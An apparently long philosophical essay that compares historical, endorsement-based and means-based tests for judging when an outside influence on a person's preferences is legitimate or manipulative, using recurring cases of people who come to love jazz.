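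Being able to stop has to include being able to think rationally about whether to stop. Weimer describes a second addict, who has exceptional willpower and access to good rehabilitation programmes. She could quit if she decided to, but heroin has left her unable to consider rationally whether she should, so she is as stuck as Alice. Weimer concludes that a person keeps control of a preference only if she can recognise when new evidence calls for reconsidering it and can then act on what she decides. Luther would meet this condition if he could have taken seriously reliable evidence that a translator had inserted the biblical passages he relied on. Ammann's criterion needs the same addition, because someone who cannot think about leaving is unlikely to use an exit.

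### Upbringing

Children are a problem for all these tests. A toddler cannot assess or redirect her parents' methods, and she often resists them. When her parents teach her to share her toys, they bypass her judgement because she has very little. Few people would call this manipulation, and an adult whose generosity began that way seems no less autonomous.

A person can't have chosen all her motives later on, either. Garnett argues that every choice rests on motives the chooser already has. If she chose those, she did so because of earlier motives, and so on. Nobody has made an infinite number of choices, so some of her motives must be unchosen.

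Garnett treats control by others as a matter of degree. On his account, one person subjects another to a foreign will by getting her to do something through means she would repudiate if she knew about them. The degree depends on how strongly she would repudiate the attempt, how much it raises the chance that she does the thing, and how specific the aim is. He imagines a school called Indoctrination High, which instils a fixed system of beliefs that pupils never question, and another called Enlightened College, which teaches its beliefs as provisional and trains pupils to criticise them. The college's teachers want their pupils to believe whatever turns out to be true, which is a less specific aim than getting them to believe a list of doctrines, and they can't reliably predict what their graduates will conclude. They therefore control those graduates less, even though the children at neither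 school agreed to the teaching. Garnett suggests reserving the word "indoctrination" for schooling that leaves people with too little independence to live well.

The answer works for the two schools but gives odd results for some families. Parents who make their daughter almost incapable of cruelty have more influence over her adult conduct than parents who leave her undecided about cruelty, yet we wouldn't normally call them indoctrinators. Garnett can reply that she would not repudiate their influence, but he counts her approval only if it isn't a product of subjection to someone's will, and hers may well come from the same upbringing.

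Mele's account offers a different solution. It treats a value as illegitimate only if the person acquired it in a way that bypassed capacities they already had, and a very young child has almost none of these capacities. By this standard, parents can legitimately teach a young child to share, but it seems they can also legitimately teach a two-year-old to hate the neighbours. Anyone who objects to the second case must appeal to something else, such as what the parents taught.

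### The capacity to resist has a history too

Earlier influences also shape what an adult resists. Take the girl whose family taught her that women should not read, and suppose she would have refused to go to school if someone had told her it would make her love books. The 1991 conditions then do not count her love of reading as her own, because her family's teaching would have led her to resist its development. Christman's second condition discounts a failure to resist that comes from stunted reflection, but it does not discount resistance with the same cause. The demand for minimal rationality may not help, since her beliefs about women and books could be consistent.

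Christman's later condition removes the veto. As an adult, she can look back on both influences and side with the school. But a woman who loved books and then joined a sect that forbids them might look back with equal conviction and side with the sect.

A defender can reply that a capacity can work well even if it came from other people's influence. Children learn arithmetic from teachers and can then catch their teachers' mistakes. If reflection is similar, what matters is whether a person can use it to question the influences that produced it. By this standard, a school that teaches her to criticise the school does better than a family that forbids such questioning. The reply seems right, and it explains much of the difference between Garnett's two schools. But it makes the test depend much less on history and much more on what the person can do now, and the dean could have left Beth's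 critical skills as sharp as Ann's.

### Indoctrination that passes

A child might grow up in a gentle, closed community where everyone she loves teaches the same doctrine. The elders let her hear only weak objections. She reasons her way to the doctrine, resists nothing, and holds beliefs that fit together. As an adult, she looks back on her upbringing with gratitude. She is free to leave and never wants to. She appears to pass both versions of Christman's test and much of Ammann's. Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* raises this sort of problem for a rival theory, on which people are autonomous when their desires form an integrated whole. Christman objects that manipulation can shape an entire life coherently, just as it can shape a single set of desires.

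His conditions can be partly defended. If she had learned that the elders picked weak objections on purpose, she might have rebelled, and then she would fail the first condition. This is why the later version requires an adequate description of the history. But she might instead conclude that the elders were right to protect her, and then she would pass.

Garnett considers a harder case, again from Mele. Diana, a supremely intelligent being, creates an embryo because she has worked out that it will grow into a man called Ernie, who thirty years later will deliberate rationally and do exactly what she wants. Ordinary indoctrinators have to keep minds closed because they can't predict what open-minded people will do, but Diana can leave Ernie's mind open and still get her way. Garnett counts Ernie as heavily subject to her will, since she had a specific aim and was certain to achieve it. That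 seems fair, but the verdict depends on Diana's aims and powers, and nothing in Ernie's own experience of forming his values would reveal the problem.

The alternative is to accept that the woman in the closed community is autonomous. If she has thought her life through, an outsider who overrides her replaces her judgement with his own. This is a good reason to leave her alone, but a much weaker reason to excuse the elders. We would have to examine their methods to say what they did wrong.

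### Daniel, Elsa and Finley

Daniel, who taught himself to love jazz, passes every version of the test. He paid attention to the change throughout, wanted it, and could have given up after any concert. His early boredom doesn't count as resistance, because he was trying to overcome it.

Elsa fails the 1991 conditions whether or not she resisted, because the cult's drugs and psychological techniques inhibit reflection. She also fails Ammann's criterion, though Ammann allows that she may have freely chosen her first contacts with the cult. But the tests would give different results if the story changed slightly. If Elsa, sober and well informed, had asked the cult to use these methods to give her a taste for jazz, Christman's early view could count the taste as her own. Whether she passed Ammann's criterion would still depend on whether she could have stopped the process partway through. If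 Elsa now learns everything the cult did and is glad of it, she may pass Christman's later condition, for the same reason Beth may.

How to judge Finley's case depends on facts that the story leaves out. If Finley had learned in the first week that software was choosing the videos to keep people watching, Finley might not have minded, or might have deleted the app. Ammann considers the change less self-directed than Daniel's because Finley had no prior inkling that jazz might be worth the effort. She adds that such platforms can encourage compulsive use, which makes it harder to reflect and change course. But she thinks the interference was far milder than Elsa's, so her verdict is mixed.

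Finley may have acquired two preferences, a love of jazz and a habit of watching videos. Christman's conditions apply to one desire at a time, so they can give a different verdict on each. If the company wanted only to keep people watching, and gardening videos would have served that aim equally well, then on Garnett's measure it had little control over Finley's taste in music and more over how Finley spent the evening. Not every historical test gives weight to the company's aims. De Marco and Cyr explain that philosophers who object to the bypassing of judgement do so even when a natural force is responsible. But Finley also went to concerts and read books, which gave plenty of chances to find jazz dull, so the love of jazz has a fair claim to be Finley's own. The habit of watching has a weaker claim. If Finley now judges it best to stop but can't, Finley is in Alice's position and, unlike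 Alice, didn't choose to start.

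## Judging by what the person endorses, before, after or on reflection

We could ask whether a person is glad to have a preference, instead of tracing how she came by it. This takes her own judgement seriously and needs no theory of upbringing. But an influence on her preferences may also change her answer, so we have to decide which answer counts. It could be the one she gives now, the one she would have given beforehand, the one she will give after living with the change, or the one she would give if she knew everything relevant.

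### Wanting to want something

Harry Frankfurt worked out the best-known version of this test in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). People want things such as a cigarette, but they also have higher-order preferences about what to want or which wants to act on. Frankfurt compared two addicts with the same craving for a drug. The unwilling addict hates the craving and wants to act on some other desire instead. The willing addict is glad of it and would try to revive it if it weakened. On Frankfurt's account, the willing addict has made the desire his own, while the unwilling addict gives in to a desire he rejects.

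On this account, it doesn't matter where a desire came from, which makes the account useful to a defender of advertising. Arrington (1982), in *Advertising and behavior control*, imagines seeing a television commercial for Grecian Formula 16, a hair-colouring product, and suddenly wanting to be young again. He agrees with Hayek that a desire can be his own even if he learned it from the culture around him. For Arrington, it is his own unless he disowns it, as a kleptomaniac may disown his desire to steal. He admits to disowning one desire, for a steak sauce with an infuriating commercial. But he says he fully accepts most of the desires advertising has given him, citing as evidence that he often buys the same product again "without regret or remorse".

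Five years later, Crisp, in *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire*, replied that Arrington had overlooked another higher-order preference, many people's strong desire not to be manipulated without their knowledge and for no good reason. A man may be happy to want the hair colouring, but reject the desire when he learns that the commercial worked by linking the product to his unconscious wishes for power and sex. Actors' body language also affects audiences unconsciously, but Crisp makes an exception for it because people go to the theatre for that. He adds that repeat purchases prove little, since a very effective manipulation would produce them too.

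His clearest case is a cinema in New Jersey that reportedly flashed ice cream advertisements too briefly for the audience to notice. He thinks that customers who were told about the advertisements would still crave ice cream but would no longer accept the craving. Such reports deserve suspicion, but the example works equally well as a hypothetical. The market researcher James Vicary made the most famous report in 1957 and later admitted that he had too little data to support it.

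Crisp's reply improves on Arrington's test by letting a person object to how she got a desire as well as to the desire. But she then has two conflicting higher-order preferences, because she likes wanting the product and dislikes how she came to want it. Crisp assumes that the dislike should win. He suggests that people who say they don't mind ought to, and that their not minding may be a sign of "profound manipulation". He is then no longer relying on what they endorse, because on his view the advertiser has wronged them if they object and may have wronged them more deeply if they don't. Crisp could be right about some of them, but he would need a reason that doesn't depend on their own approval.

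### Approval that comes from the same influence

The philosopher Richard Lippke raised a related problem in 1989. Aylsworth explains in *Autonomy and Manipulation* that Lippke thought advertising sells a way of life along with individual products. A woman who has learned from thousands of commercials that buying things makes people happy will probably approve of her desire for a new car. We can't rely on her approval to judge the desire if both came from the commercials. Similarly, Beth approves of her devotion to philosophy because her dean had brainwashers give her a colleague's values.

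A higher-order preference can be less the person's own than the desire it is about. Suppose a gay man grew up in a church that taught him to be ashamed of his attraction to men, and he wishes he didn't feel it. By Frankfurt's standard, the attraction is alien to him and the wish to be rid of it is his own. Most people who know his history would say the reverse, because the church had far more to do with what he thinks about his desires than with the desires themselves.

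One could require that the higher-order preference also be authentic, but if its authenticity depends on a third-order preference, the third needs a fourth, and so on. Frankfurt answered that a person can commit herself to a desire so decisively that no further question arises. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that this looks arbitrary, since she could be refusing to ask. Frankfurt later compared her to someone who checks a sum, gets the same answer, sees no reason to doubt it and stops. That seems a good answer to Watson's objection, because nobody thinks the sum needs checking forever. It helps less with influence, since thorough indoctrination also leaves people with no doubts.

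*Disputing Autonomy (2008)* divides the responses to the regress into two groups. Frankfurt and Michael Bratman look at the structure of the person's present attitudes. Gerald Dworkin, Christman and Mele add conditions on how she came to hold them. The second approach brings back the historical test and its difficulties.

A person's higher-order preferences may also change over time. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested that people facing a choice that will change them should consult these preferences. Strohmaier and Messerli apply this to Anne, who wants to go on travelling but expects that if she had a baby she would come to prefer settling down. She can ask whether she would rather be a woman who prefers travelling or one who prefers settling down. But motherhood may change her answer, and then she has to choose between her present higher-order preference and her future one.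 She could also become a woman who loves family life, as she wished, and still be miserable in it.

### The nobleman's earlier self

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a young nobleman in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard the man asking for her consent as a corrupted later self and not as her husband.

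If he does ask in middle age, Parfit thinks his wife might feel as though she had obligations to two different people. The young man had a plausible claim to judge what would count as corruption, because he saw the danger coming and cared about what he stood to lose. But the older man has spent years learning what land, money and peasants are like, and may have changed his mind for good reasons. If the earlier self's judgment always takes priority, nobody can outgrow a conviction they held firmly enough at twenty.

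Some decision theorists favour the earlier self for a different reason. Strohmaier and Messerli report Yoaav Isaacs's view that an agent should do what best serves her current preferences, given her current beliefs. On this view, Anne should keep travelling, even if that stops a future Anne from getting what she would want. This makes sense if rationality means choosing suitable means to one's present ends. But what is rational for Anne to do before the change doesn't settle whether the change would be bad for her.

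An earlier self may also care about the later one. If Luke realises he will want to retire and go fishing, he may start saving for it now, so that his present preferences already allow for his future ones. Or he may despise the idler he will become and save less to spite him. Strohmaier and Messerli think such conflicts do happen, though not often, and that present preferences alone can't settle them.

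### What the later self knows

The later self's judgment should carry more weight when the earlier self couldn't have known what she was judging. L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that this is true of some of the largest choices people make. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what it is like to have it, as tasting a durian fruit does, and personally transformative if it changes her core preferences. Having a first child can be both. People usually choose by imagining what each future would be like for them and estimating how good it would be. Paul holds that nobody can do this for parenthood beforehand, and that statistics about other parents are too coarse to substitute for it. She suggests that people decide instead by how much they value finding out what their new life and new self would be like.

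Her critics reply that one can learn how good an experience is without knowing what it feels like. Strohmaier and Messerli cite a survey in which about a fifth of parents regretted becoming parents, so Anne can reasonably guess that she wouldn't, unless she particularly resembles those who do. They also cite work by Messerli and a colleague, who found that people mispredict their happiness as badly for ordinary experiences as for transformative ones. If that finding is right, it undermines the claim that transformative choices are special, though it doesn't make anyone's forecasts more reliable.

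In Paul's cases, people choose the change for themselves. When someone else causes it, the later self's greater knowledge is a weaker defence, because the influence also shaped the standards she judges by. A convert knows what faith is like, which her earlier self did not, but she judges it as a believer. If she had remained a sceptic, she would have learned what it is like to be one at fifty, and would judge that life by a sceptic's standards.

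Cass Sunstein faced this difficulty with nudges. He and Richard Thaler wrote in *Nudge* (2008) that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". In a 2018 article titled after this phrase, Sunstein distinguishes several kinds of case. A driver who already knows where she wants to go benefits from a navigation device in her own judgment. A smoker who wants to quit can welcome help with self-control. But sometimes a nudge shapes the preferences by which people will later judge it, or people would be content with the results of either of two nudges. Sunstein accepts that his criterion gives no unique answer in these cases. He suggests looking directly at people's welfare, or at what informed people choose when they must choose actively.

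A company that relied on the later self's approval could make almost any change to a person's preferences, as long as the change also led the person to approve of it. The company would have an incentive to produce customers who are easy to please. One way to block this is to approve a change only if every self the person could have become would agree to it. A later section examines this requirement in a formal model.

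### Growing into a value

In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard argues that people can rationally work towards values they don't yet have, which would connect their earlier and later selves. Her example is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she hopes to come to love classical music. The student can't yet act on a love of the music, and if she only wanted an easy grade, she would have no reason to listen harder than the grade required. Callard says that she acts on a "proleptic" reason, one that anticipates a fuller reason she will have later. The student knows that she doesn't yet fully grasp what is good about the music, and she treats that as something to correct.

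Callard's account answers part of Paul's challenge. Callard argues that the student changes gradually, learning some of the outcome's value each week and using what she learns to guide what she does next. A single decision would require her to know that value in advance. Her earlier self also has a part in the change, but not a veto, because she already sees her current taste as something to improve.

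Aspiration explains one good way to acquire a value, but not everyone who goes through a legitimate change aspires to it. People fall in love with cities they moved to for work. Aspiring to a value also doesn't guarantee a good result. A recruit who strains to feel the devotion she sees in older members of a sect treats her present feelings as inadequate, just as the music student does. We could say that the recruit aspires to something worthless and the student to something good, but then we are judging what they have come to value instead of relying on what they endorse.

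### Averaging the selves

Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), treats a person's past, present and future selves as a group. He takes the utility that each self assigns to an outcome and averages them, weighted by how much each self should count. Strohmaier and Messerli work through an example with Anne, whose past and future selves rate settling down at 2 and travelling at 1, while her present self rates them the other way round. With weights of 0.1 for the past, 0.6 for the present and 0.3 for the future, settling down scores 1.4 and travelling scores 1.6, so she should travel. If there is also a second possible future Anne who would rate settling down at 5, and the two possible future selves split the future's weight equally, settling down scores 1.85 and she should settle down instead.

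Pettigrew meant this as advice for people making their own choices, but the same arithmetic can be used on an influence. Imagine that a religious retreat turns a competitive salesman into a contemplative. Before it, he rates the influenced life 2 and the uninfluenced life 8. Afterwards he rates them 9 and 3. Let *w* be the weight on the earlier self and 1 − *w* the weight on the later one. Then:

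- the influenced life scores 2*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 7*w*;
- the uninfluenced life scores 8*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 5*w*;
- the influenced life leads by 6 − 12*w*.

The retreat did him good by a margin of 1.2 if *w* is 0.4, and harmed him by the same margin if *w* is 0.6. The verdict changes at one half, even though both selves' ratings stay the same.

We could try to set *w*, the earlier self's weight, by combining the two selves' opinions about it. Suppose the earlier self thinks he deserves a weight of 0.8, and the later self thinks the earlier one deserves 0.3. We could average these opinions using *w* itself, which means solving *w* = 0.8*w* + 0.3(1 − *w*) and gives *w* = 0.6. But neither self proposed that rule, and we would have to defend it to the one who loses by it. The rule also fails in the case that matters most, when each self claims all the weight, because the equation then becomes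 *w* = *w*, which any value satisfies.

Even an agreed weight might not be enough to settle whether the influence was harmful. A utility scale represents only the order of a person's options and the relative sizes of the gaps between them, so doubling the earlier self's numbers, to 4 and 16, leaves his preferences unchanged. But the influenced life now leads by 6 − 18*w*, and at a weight of 0.4 the verdict switches from benefit to harm. To rule this out, we need a way to say that one point for the salesman equals one point for the contemplative. Isaacs presses a similar objection about comparing different people. Pettigrew replies that a person's selves know one another's minds much better than strangers do. That makes the comparison easier, but we still need a way to make it.

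Pettigrew recognizes that the weights given to past, present and future selves need independent justification. He thinks rationality puts few strict limits on them, and looks for weights that are reasonable in a broader sense. In his view, a past self who made sacrifices for the present one has some claim to consideration, and selves deserve more weight the more memories, beliefs and values they share with the present self. He wants to spare people the alienation of, say, a student who despises money but studies business because he expects to care about money one day.

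These are sensible reasons for someone deciding now. But when we judge an influence that has already happened, the appeal to shared values makes the answer depend on when we ask. Before the retreat, the salesman should discount the contemplative because they have little in common, and afterwards the contemplative should discount the salesman for the same reason. The deeper the change of values, the more each should discount the other.

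People are also poor at reporting what they used to want. Strohmaier and Messerli doubt that people accurately remember how much they valued past experiences, and participants in the card experiments couldn't reliably say which face they had chosen a moment before. Anyone who wants the salesman's ratings would therefore need to record them before he leaves.

### The fully informed self

The remaining judge is the person as she would be if she knew everything relevant and thought it through. This idea is appealing in small cases, where better information clearly improves a desire. Loeb (1995) describes wanting to see a man hanged and then learning that he is the defence attorney, not the accused. Loeb quotes Peter Railton's version of the idea, on which a person's good is what she would want herself to want if she were fully and vividly informed about herself and her circumstances. The informed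 self acts as an adviser. She doesn't need a map of the city, but she would want her lost and ignorant counterpart to have one.

If every well-informed version of a person gave the same advice, that advice would be a good baseline, and it would explain what a swindler does wrong. The problem arises when being well informed includes knowing what other lives are like. Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) begins with choices such as whether to lead a religious or a secular life, or whether to go into the arts or business, where each path would give us different loves and hates. Knowing a life of prayer from the inside requires a temperament that responds to prayer, while knowing another life may require one that finds prayer empty. Rosati doubts that one person could properly appreciate all of these lives and still be a single person with a settled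 point of view.

If we imagine her living the lives one after another, the order matters. Suppose a season of wonderful concerts moves her liking for jazz halfway from its current level to 10, and a season of tedious ones moves it halfway to 0. She starts at 4. If the wonderful season comes first, she goes up to 7 and then down to 3.5. If it comes second, she goes down to 2 and then up to 6. The same two experiences leave her liking jazz less than when she started in the first case, and more in the second. By contrast, someone who updates her beliefs on two pieces of evidence by the standard rules of probability reaches the same conclusion whichever she hears first.

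David Sobel (1994) considered making a person forget each life she tries before she starts the next, then giving all the memories back at the end. This removes the effect of the order in which she lives them, but how she compares the memories still depends on her character, and a cautious woman may compare them differently from a reckless one. Horne argues in *Too many cooks* (2022) that this leaves too many ideal selves to give a person definite guidance.

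Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values*, worries about the same indeterminacy in the view that what a person should value depends on what an idealised version of him would value. Choosing between ways of idealising already requires values. If the person chooses a procedure using his current values, he gives those values an authority they were supposed to get from the procedure. Carlsmith also asks why he should defer to the result. He imagines choosing between creating the favourite world of a vastly enhanced version of himself and creating a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, and he can at least see the appeal of the puppies. According to Norlin's (1995) review of Rosati's article, Rosati's argument starts from a similar idea, that what is good for someone must connect with what she cares about.

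Carlsmith ends up treating idealised selves as advisers he can trust to different degrees, and leaves the decision to his present self. That seems right as advice to someone wondering what to value. It is much less useful to an outsider assessing an influence, because the influence may have changed the person making the decision.

Idealisation is still useful for derived preferences that rest on a mistaken belief, because learning the facts in nearly any order would correct the belief. A basic preference may not involve a mistake. The salesman and the contemplative could both know every fact about the two lives and still disagree.

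### Who approves of the love of jazz

All of Daniel's selves approve of his coming to like jazz. Before he liked it, he wanted to find out what his friend heard in it, so his earlier self favours the change even though he slept through the concert. In this he resembles Callard's music student. He is glad of the change now and presumably will be later. A fully informed Daniel might have recommended the cello instead, but he would have no reason to want to undo his liking for jazz.

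Elsa's love of jazz does surprisingly well on these tests. Her cult venerates the love of jazz, so she probably wants to love it, which makes the love her own by Frankfurt's test. If she stays in the cult, she will also approve of it later. Before she joined, she had little against jazz, though she would very likely have objected to the drugs. Crisp would treat her wish not to be manipulated as decisive, but the cult may have taught her to welcome its methods. What a fully informed Elsa would endorse depends on which Elsa we inform. Told exactly what the cult did, the woman who had not yet joined would probably be appalled, while the believer might thank it. We can choose the woman who had not yet joined only if we have already decided that the cult's influence doesn't count.

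Finley had no particular attitude to jazz, so suppose earlier Finley rates the lives with and without it equally at 5, and later Finley rates them 9 and 3. If *w* is the weight given to the earlier self, the life with jazz scores 6(1 − *w*) higher, which is positive unless the earlier self has all the weight. But if the recommender system had shown a month of gardening videos instead, Finley might have come to feel the same way about roses, and the same sum would then favour gardening. So although Finley's endorsement leaves no complaint about the jazz, it gives the company no reason to have chosen it. Finley may still have a complaint about the habit of watching if Finley wishes it were weaker, because Finley would then resemble Frankfurt's unwilling addict.

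## Judging by the means of influence

If an influence also produced the person's approval of it, we can't rely on that approval to judge whether the influence was acceptable. We can look instead at what the influencer did. This might explain what went wrong in the gentle, closed community whose elders let a child hear only weak objections to their doctrine. She may grow up free and grateful, but the elders may still have treated her unfairly.

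Philosophers mostly discuss objectionable means of influence under the term "manipulation", which they distinguish from both coercion and rational persuasion (offering evidence and arguments). They agree on little else about manipulation. Some influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion seems harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of dressing up for an interview, which makes a good impression but is little evidence of what the applicant is like on other days.

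"Manipulation" also covers tricks that don't affect the target's mind. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, retells a story about a man whom a psychiatric clinic refuses to admit. He tells the admitting officer that he will climb a water tower and make a scene, then does so. The police think he is suicidal and bring him back, so the officer has to admit him. The man changed what the police believed, but he changed only the options of the officer, who still didn't want to admit him. We are concerned here with influence on the mind.

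Three cases help distinguish the definitions. In the first, a cigarette packet carries a picture of a diseased lung, which gives smokers no new information. In the second, a child nags a parent for an ice cream. In the third, from *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014), a presidential candidate quotes Scripture at his public appearances to win over religious conservatives, although he is very sceptical that God exists.

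### Bypassing reason and hiding the influence

On one definition, manipulation bypasses the target's reason. This fits Beth, whose dean had brainwashers replace her values, and it would fit subliminal advertising if that worked as well as people imagine. But the definition leaves out most everyday manipulation. The candidate relies on voters' reasoning when he expects them to infer from his quotations that he shares their beliefs. A parent who gives in to nagging has usually thought the decision over.

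We could widen the definition to cover any influence that works by something other than reasons. It would then include the picture of the lung, and also asking someone to imagine being treated the way they treat others, which is an ordinary part of moral argument. We could exclude these by saying that some emotions are reasonable, such as a smoker's fear of lung disease. But we would then have to say which emotions are reasonable, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is close to the question the definition was supposed to answer.

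In 2019, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum defined manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Their definition fits a doctor who steers a patient by describing a treatment's death rate instead of its survival rate. Nagging is a counterexample, because parents always notice it. Other philosophers have proposed that the manipulator hides his intention, and not necessarily the influence, but a child nagging for an ice cream hides neither. The choice between these versions matters for the candidate, because voters hear every quotation but don't know that he doubts what he is quoting.

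### Trickery and pressure

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is a kind of trickery. He argued that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that a manipulator tries to make another person fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Iago, for example, uses a planted handkerchief to make Othello jealous of a faithful wife. For Noggle, whether someone is manipulating depends on the manipulator's own ideals, just as whether someone is lying depends on what the speaker believes. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard.

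By this definition, the candidate is a manipulator, because he wants voters to believe something false about him. The health officials who chose the picture of the lung are manipulators only if they think the fear it causes is excessive but useful. Nagging doesn't fit the definition, because the child can succeed without the parent believing anything false. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* gives a similar counterexample, in which Mark, a terrible cook, tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he made. She may be right to believe him and to worry.

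Mark's threat better fits a definition of manipulation as pressure, which makes the consequences of refusing worse without going as far as coercion. Faden, Beauchamp and King described a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The patient could refuse, but it would be awkward. Nagging works the same way. But the candidate and Iago put no pressure on anyone, and most philosophers who discuss pressure claim only that it is one kind of manipulation.

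We could combine the two definitions and say that manipulation is either trickery or pressure. That covers most cases, but it doesn't explain what the two have in common. Noggle's more recent answer is that both cause mistakes, since people who give in to pressure act against their own better judgement. Some do, but a parent who buys a pestering child an ice cream to get twenty minutes of quiet may not be making a mistake.

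Pressure often changes what people do without changing what they want. Carola, for example, eats the lunch under pressure but still dislikes it. If the pressure lasts, it can also change what people want, as when a student who drinks to keep his place in a fraternity comes to enjoy drinking.

### When good arguments manipulate

Gorin argues that someone can manipulate others using nothing but good arguments. Suppose a man plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months. To earn your trust, he gives you sensible advice, makes true claims that you can check and argues soundly. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. You had good reasons to believe everything he told you. Yet if you later read about the plan in his diary, you could fairly say that he had been manipulating you.

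He later defined manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, a definition quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The target may reason well, because the failure can lie in how the influencer decides what to say. This definition seems too broad, since a host who jokes to put a shy guest at ease isn't tracking reasons either, and few people would object to him. On Massimo Renzo's narrower definition, a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she fails to do what she should or does it for the wrong reason. That excludes the host, but it also seems to exclude the man with the diary, whose advice was good.

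A more common way to manipulate with sound arguments is to leave something out. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna and Bob discussing abortion. Anna knows some true facts about fetal development that would make Bob doubt her position. She thinks he would be wrong to doubt it, so she doesn't mention them. Breakey calls this manipulation even if her arguments are sound and her conclusion is true. Bob wants to decide on all the evidence he would consider relevant, and Anna's method would fail if he knew she was using it. Breakey makes an exception when the listener has good reason to expect omissions, as a juror or a customer does.

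The elders' behaviour is much like Anna's. If they kept the strong objections from the child because they thought the objections would mislead her, they manipulated her, even if they were sincere and their doctrine was true. She had no reason to suspect it. This complaint about the elders applies whether or not she is autonomous now.

Klenk locates the fault in what manipulators fail to care about. On his definition, an influencer avoids manipulation only if two things are true:

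1. she would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed reasons to the target;
2. the method she chose does reveal reasons.

Klenk's best case is a politician who gives voters good arguments for protecting the environment but doesn't care about it herself. She used those arguments because they won votes, and would have used bad ones if they had worked better. The definition also covers people who, without realising what they are doing, sulk until they get their way. But taken literally, the second condition counts a teacher as a manipulator if her honest explanation only confuses the class. Klenk could avoid this by requiring only that the influencer try to choose a method that reveals reasons, which is how he describes the idea elsewhere in the paper.

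The definitions give these answers to whether each of the three cases is manipulation:

| Definition | Picture of a diseased lung | Nagging | Insincere Scripture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No | No | No |
| Hidden influence | No | No | Only if a hidden motive is enough |
| Trickery | Only if officials think the fear is excessive | No | Yes |
| Pressure | No | Yes | No |
| Failure to track reasons | No, if the fear helps smokers act on a known risk | Arguable, since quiet is a reason to give in | Yes |
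| Indifference to reasons | Depends on why officials chose it | Yes | Yes |

Some philosophers conclude that no definition of manipulation will work. Felicia Ackerman thinks the word covers a loose group of features, none of which every case must have. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) proposes a broad formula, influence that does not respect a person's "capacity for reflective and deliberative choice", but we still need to know what respecting that capacity involves. According to Jongepier and Klenk's *Introduction and overview of chapters* (2022), Anne Barnhill advises asking what worries people when they call an influence manipulative, and then whether that feature is really a problem. This works well for lies and threats, but less well when the worry is that someone has changed what another person fundamentally wants.

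### Reasons to want something

Most of these definitions contrast manipulation with giving people good reasons. We know roughly what giving good reasons means for beliefs and derived preferences, which new facts can correct. But if someone simply prefers a quiet life to a famous one, it isn't clear what evidence could show that they are mistaken.

On a view usually traced to David Hume, reasoning can tell people how to get what they want, but not what to want for its own sake. If that is right, nobody can change a basic preference by rational persuasion, and we can apply a test that requires rational persuasion in only two ways. We could fail every change that came about in some other way. Then a grandmother who gives a boy a lifelong love of birds by taking him out at night to hear owls fails the test, as does a hypnotist who implants the same love. Or we could apply the test only to attitudes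 that reasons can change. Then both the grandmother and the hypnotist pass, provided the hypnotist told no lies.

The alternative is that there can be reasons for or against basic preferences. If so, birdsong may be worth loving and cruelty not, and people can be right or wrong about such things. The grandmother then showed the boy something good, while a gang that taught him to enjoy cruelty would have given him a desire he has no reason to have. These verdicts are sensible, but they depend on a view about what is worth wanting. Judging by the means of influence was attractive because it seemed not to require such a view.

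We could require only that a person's desires fit her own view of what she has reason to do. An implanted craving that she thinks she should resist would fail this requirement. But the dean's brainwashers changed Beth's view of what matters along with her desires, so the two fit perfectly.

The same difficulty arises in one of Gorin's cases. Jacques believes that without God, life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, shows him the strongest arguments against God's existence. Jacques is convinced and ends his life. On what Gorin calls the narrow reading, the function of our rational capacities is to serve the aims and beliefs we already have, so James did nothing to impede those capacities. On the wide reading, their function is to guide us by whatever reasons there really are, so we can say that Jacques went terribly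 wrong.

When an influence changes someone's basic preferences, the narrow reading again leaves us to choose whether to judge by her old aims or her new ones. The wide reading avoids this choice, but only by relying on a view about what she has reason to want.

One partial solution is to ask whether the method would have worked equally well to instill a different preference. The owls won the boy over, and an evening of traffic noise would not have, whereas a skilled enough hypnotist could have made him love traffic noise just as easily. We can see this difference without deciding whether birds are worth loving, and it helps explain why showing people things seems more respectful than conditioning them. Klenk allows for the difference by accepting that a picture or a display of emotion can reveal reasons. But heroin also wins people over by its own qualities, so a dealer who hands out free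 samples would pass this test. To explain what is wrong with the dealer's method, we have to say that the craving isn't worth having or that it will ruin people's lives.

Another solution is to look for a separate wrong in the means of influence. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. For example, secretly drugging a man infringes his rights whatever the drug does to his tastes, so we can object to it without a theory of desire. But on this view, we can't object to an influence that infringes no such right, however thoroughly it changes people's basic preferences.

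### Nudges and the crowded subway

In a typical nudge, the manager of a school cafeteria knows that the placement of food affects how much of it people take, so he puts the healthy food where they will take more. Klenk thinks the manager manipulates his customers, because he chose the layout for its effect and not to show them reasons to eat well. Under Noggle's 1996 definition, the manager does not manipulate them, since he believes they ought to want the healthy food. Nudges that only give information, such as a calorie count, seem much less likely to be manipulative.

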